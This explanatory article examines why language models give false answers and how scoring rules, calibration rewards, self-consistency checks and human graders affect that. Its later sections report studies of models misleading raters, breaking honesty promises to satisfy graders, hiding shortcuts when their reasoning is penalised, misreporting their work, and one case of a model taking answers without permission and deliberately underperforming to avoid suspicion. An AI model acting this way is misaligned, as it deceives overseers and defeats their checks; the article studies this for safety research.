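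Better models can avoid some other kinds of error. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 said that "DEEPSEEK" contained two or three Ds. Models process text in chunks, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

The theory does not imply that hallucination is inevitable either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used only a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" for everything else. But it would be useless for most questions. The practical problem is to prevent false answers without losing too many correct ones.

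### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further using people's ratings and other rewards, which removes many common misconceptions. But most of the tests they use to measure progress give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average by guessing and zero by declining, so guessing scores better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (Kalai et al.) examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

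Tests that score only accuracy can make a less truthful model look better. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

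Giving models web search reduces errors but doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing useful, guessing still scores better than admitting ignorance.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model with a probability p of being right can then expect to score

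p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. This is more than zero only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

For t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2, but the 2026 paper gives 3.) At 60% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should decline. At 90% confidence, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. The table shows the expected score at several thresholds.

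| Chance of being right | t = 0 (no penalty) | t = 0.5 (lose 1) | t = 0.75 (lose 3) | t = 0.9 (lose 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

School exams have long penalized wrong answers. The newer part of the proposal is to tell the model the penalty, because no single confidence threshold suits every question. A made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator. A model that scores well at every stated threshold shows that it can adjust its caution to the stakes.

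Outside tests, though, people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. A carer who asks about a medicine dose does not add "answer only if you are 95% confident", so the model has to work out the stakes from the question.

### How often leading models are wrong

The 2026 paper tested four leading models from late 2025 on SimpleQA, which includes questions such as when the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. It reports their average scores with no penalty and with a one-point penalty. The shares in the table are calculated from those scores and are accurate to about one percentage point.

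| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy, but it gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 or Grok 4. A one-point penalty for each wrong answer moved it from last place to second. With a three-point penalty, all four models scored below zero even when the question stated the penalty, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

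When a wrong answer lost one point, stating that rule in the question raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Some of their wrong answers therefore came from a tendency to answer rather than abstain, which developers can change without teaching the models new facts.

All four companies have since released newer models. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, has followed later releases with its *AA-Omniscience* test (2025), which has 6,000 questions in six broad fields. The test's main score works like the rule above with a one-point penalty, multiplied by 100. At the test's launch in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points, but still only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability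 benchmark*.

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, answering 57% of questions correctly. The lowest "hallucination rate" was 17%, for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20. This rate is calculated only from the questions a model failed to get right, and is the share of them on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or giving a partial one. A model with GPT-5.5's accuracy and Grok 4.20's rate would be wrong on about 7% of all questions (17% of the remaining 43%), but no model had both. GPT-5.5's own rate was at least 25%, so it answered more than one question in ten wrongly.

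A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question. As of June 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis had reported was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. A model that small can probably answer few of the questions correctly, so a larger model that made more mistakes would serve most users better.

These question sets are full of obscure facts, so models make errors on them much more often than in everyday use. Error rates are lower on tests closer to ordinary use. With web search, GPT-5.6 Sol misjudged about 14% of statements based on Wikipedia. In Google's AI Overviews for trending searches, the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims.

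News is harder for chatbots than those two results suggest. Voronoi, a website for data graphics, reports that AI assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of cases in tests by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. This figure is for the assistants of 2025, and it can't be compared with an error rate on SimpleQA because it includes answers that credit a story to the wrong source as well as answers that state something false.

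### Training models to admit doubt

A model can decline to answer when it would otherwise make something up only if something inside it distinguishes invention from what it has learned. Earlier research that Kalai and colleagues review found signals of this difference in models' answers and internal activity. Training after pretraining can weaken the connection between these signals and what a model says. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right after pretraining, but much less closely after further training.

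Developers can use a penalty for wrong answers as a training reward as well as a test score. They can also reward accurate statements of confidence. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence q with each answer and rewarded them by

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it claims to be certain, its average reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it says 60%, its average reward is 0.36, the highest it can get with that answer. The model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right, because the best possible reward is p², which rises with p. This training improved calibration without lowering accuracy, whereas rewarding only right answers made calibration worse.

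A simpler method needs no further training. In an experiment by Kalai and colleagues, each of the four models in the SimpleQA table answered every question twice and then judged whether the answers agreed. If they did, the model gave the first answer. Otherwise, it declined to answer.

| Model | Right answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after | Wrong answers prevented for each right one lost |
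|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 4.3 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 3.3 |

This trade is worthwhile for Gemini 3 Pro if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and for GPT-5 if it does more than about a quarter as much. The method also requires three steps instead of one, so it costs more to run. It can't catch an error the model makes both times, which is likely when the error comes from a mistake repeated across its training text.

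All of these models scored lower on ordinary accuracy with the check than without it. A developer who adopted the check would have cut false answers by a third to two-thirds but dropped in the rankings.

Another approach is to ask the model for a separate report on its own failings. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a "confession" about whether it had complied with its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty and scored the main answer separately, so admitting a shortcut could not lower the answer's score. Across the tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average. However, training made the confessions only modestly more honest, and a model that represents a false statement as true would not report it as an error. The method is therefore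 better suited to revealing skipped work than to catching outdated facts.

Developers also have to weigh truthfulness against other goals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that gains in safety can reduce accuracy and that there is no accepted framework for making these trade-offs. A company could measure how much wrong answers and needless refusals harm its own users, but the right balance would still be different for lawyers than for people settling a bet.

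### When the grader can be fooled

All these methods need a person or program to tell good answers from bad ones. If raters can't do this, training rewards whatever convinces them. Wen and colleagues (2024) showed this in older models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers about long texts and programming problems. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the texts and 18.3% on the programming problems.

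The scoring rule shows how much this matters. Suppose raters approve every right answer and also a share m of the wrong ones. A model that is right with probability p then wins approval with probability p + (1 − p) × m, so answering pays whenever

p > (t − m)/(1 − m).

With t = 0.75 and raters who miss half of all errors, a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure, rather than the intended 75%. If the raters miss three-quarters of the errors, the model gains from every guess, and the developer's strict standard no longer has any effect.

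A model can also learn to do whatever it has learned the grader rewards, rather than focus on the task itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one training run, before any safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. They trained a second copy of each on documents stating the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor.

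| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version sided with the grader much more. The trend was weaker on some of the other tasks. Companies also train models further before releasing them, so ordinary users would not have used this version.

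The result is partly encouraging. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who can reliably detect dishonesty could train such a model to behave well. The danger is that the model will be dishonest when it has learned that nobody will notice. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos in which the model obtained the answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model like this could do well on a test of honesty without being honest elsewhere.

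### Punishing a model for what it admits

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of dishonesty. Penalising a model when its reasoning mentions a shortcut can make those signs harder to find. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that put this kind of pressure on the reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

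If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those signs, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so letting the grader see the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

Reading a model's reasoning can fail to reveal misreporting even without such pressure. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that models often misreported their work without any sign of planning to. A typical line of reasoning before a misleading report was "Let me summarize what I've done." Across many models, those that cheated more on long tasks also invented more answers to impossible questions, such as questions about software that doesn't exist. The study treats this as weak evidence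 of a general tendency to bluff, because some developers may have put less effort into preventing both behaviors.

### People who check answers for developers

Developers therefore need human checkers who can find an independent source, judge it and recognise a convincing mistake, the same skills that users need. But a developer can pay specialists, give them an hour instead of three minutes, and apply what they find to every later answer. For example, a pharmacist who corrects a type of dosing error during training protects carers who couldn't have spotted it.

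People who check models also have to check the tests, because a model trained against a faulty answer key, like the one in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, would lose points for correct answers wherever the key is wrong.

Ordinary users may contribute too, if a company trains its models on their ratings. Users who look up an answer before rating it help make the model more truthful, while those who reward a confident tone make it more confident. Developers can rely less on raters' skill by training models to give answers that are easier to check, as in the prover-verifier games, or by using a second AI as the grader. But the second AI may share the first one's mistakes, so people still have to test it against something else.

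### What one developer's training cannot cover

A scoring rule that awards one point for a right answer and deducts three for a wrong one works only when there is an agreed answer. It can't be used to score a verdict on whether the United States had to drop the atomic bomb. Each developer has to decide which questions have no agreed answer, and two careful developers may decide differently.

Other errors depend on facts that the user left out. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Such omissions can be more serious with medicines, because a dose that is right for most adults may be dangerous for a patient who did not mention having kidney disease. A test would mark the answer as correct, because the missing fact appears in neither the question nor the answer key. Developers can reward models for asking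 about missing facts before answering, but a model that asked about every possible complication would be tiresome to use, and some people do not know which facts matter or don't want to share them.

Honesty training also depends on developers choosing to use it. A company that penalizes its model for wrong answers may lose business to a rival whose model guesses, if customers compare models by accuracy. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the most popular tests to change, which no developer can bring about alone. And when a model's weights are open, other people can undo its honesty training by retraining a copy to stop admitting doubt.
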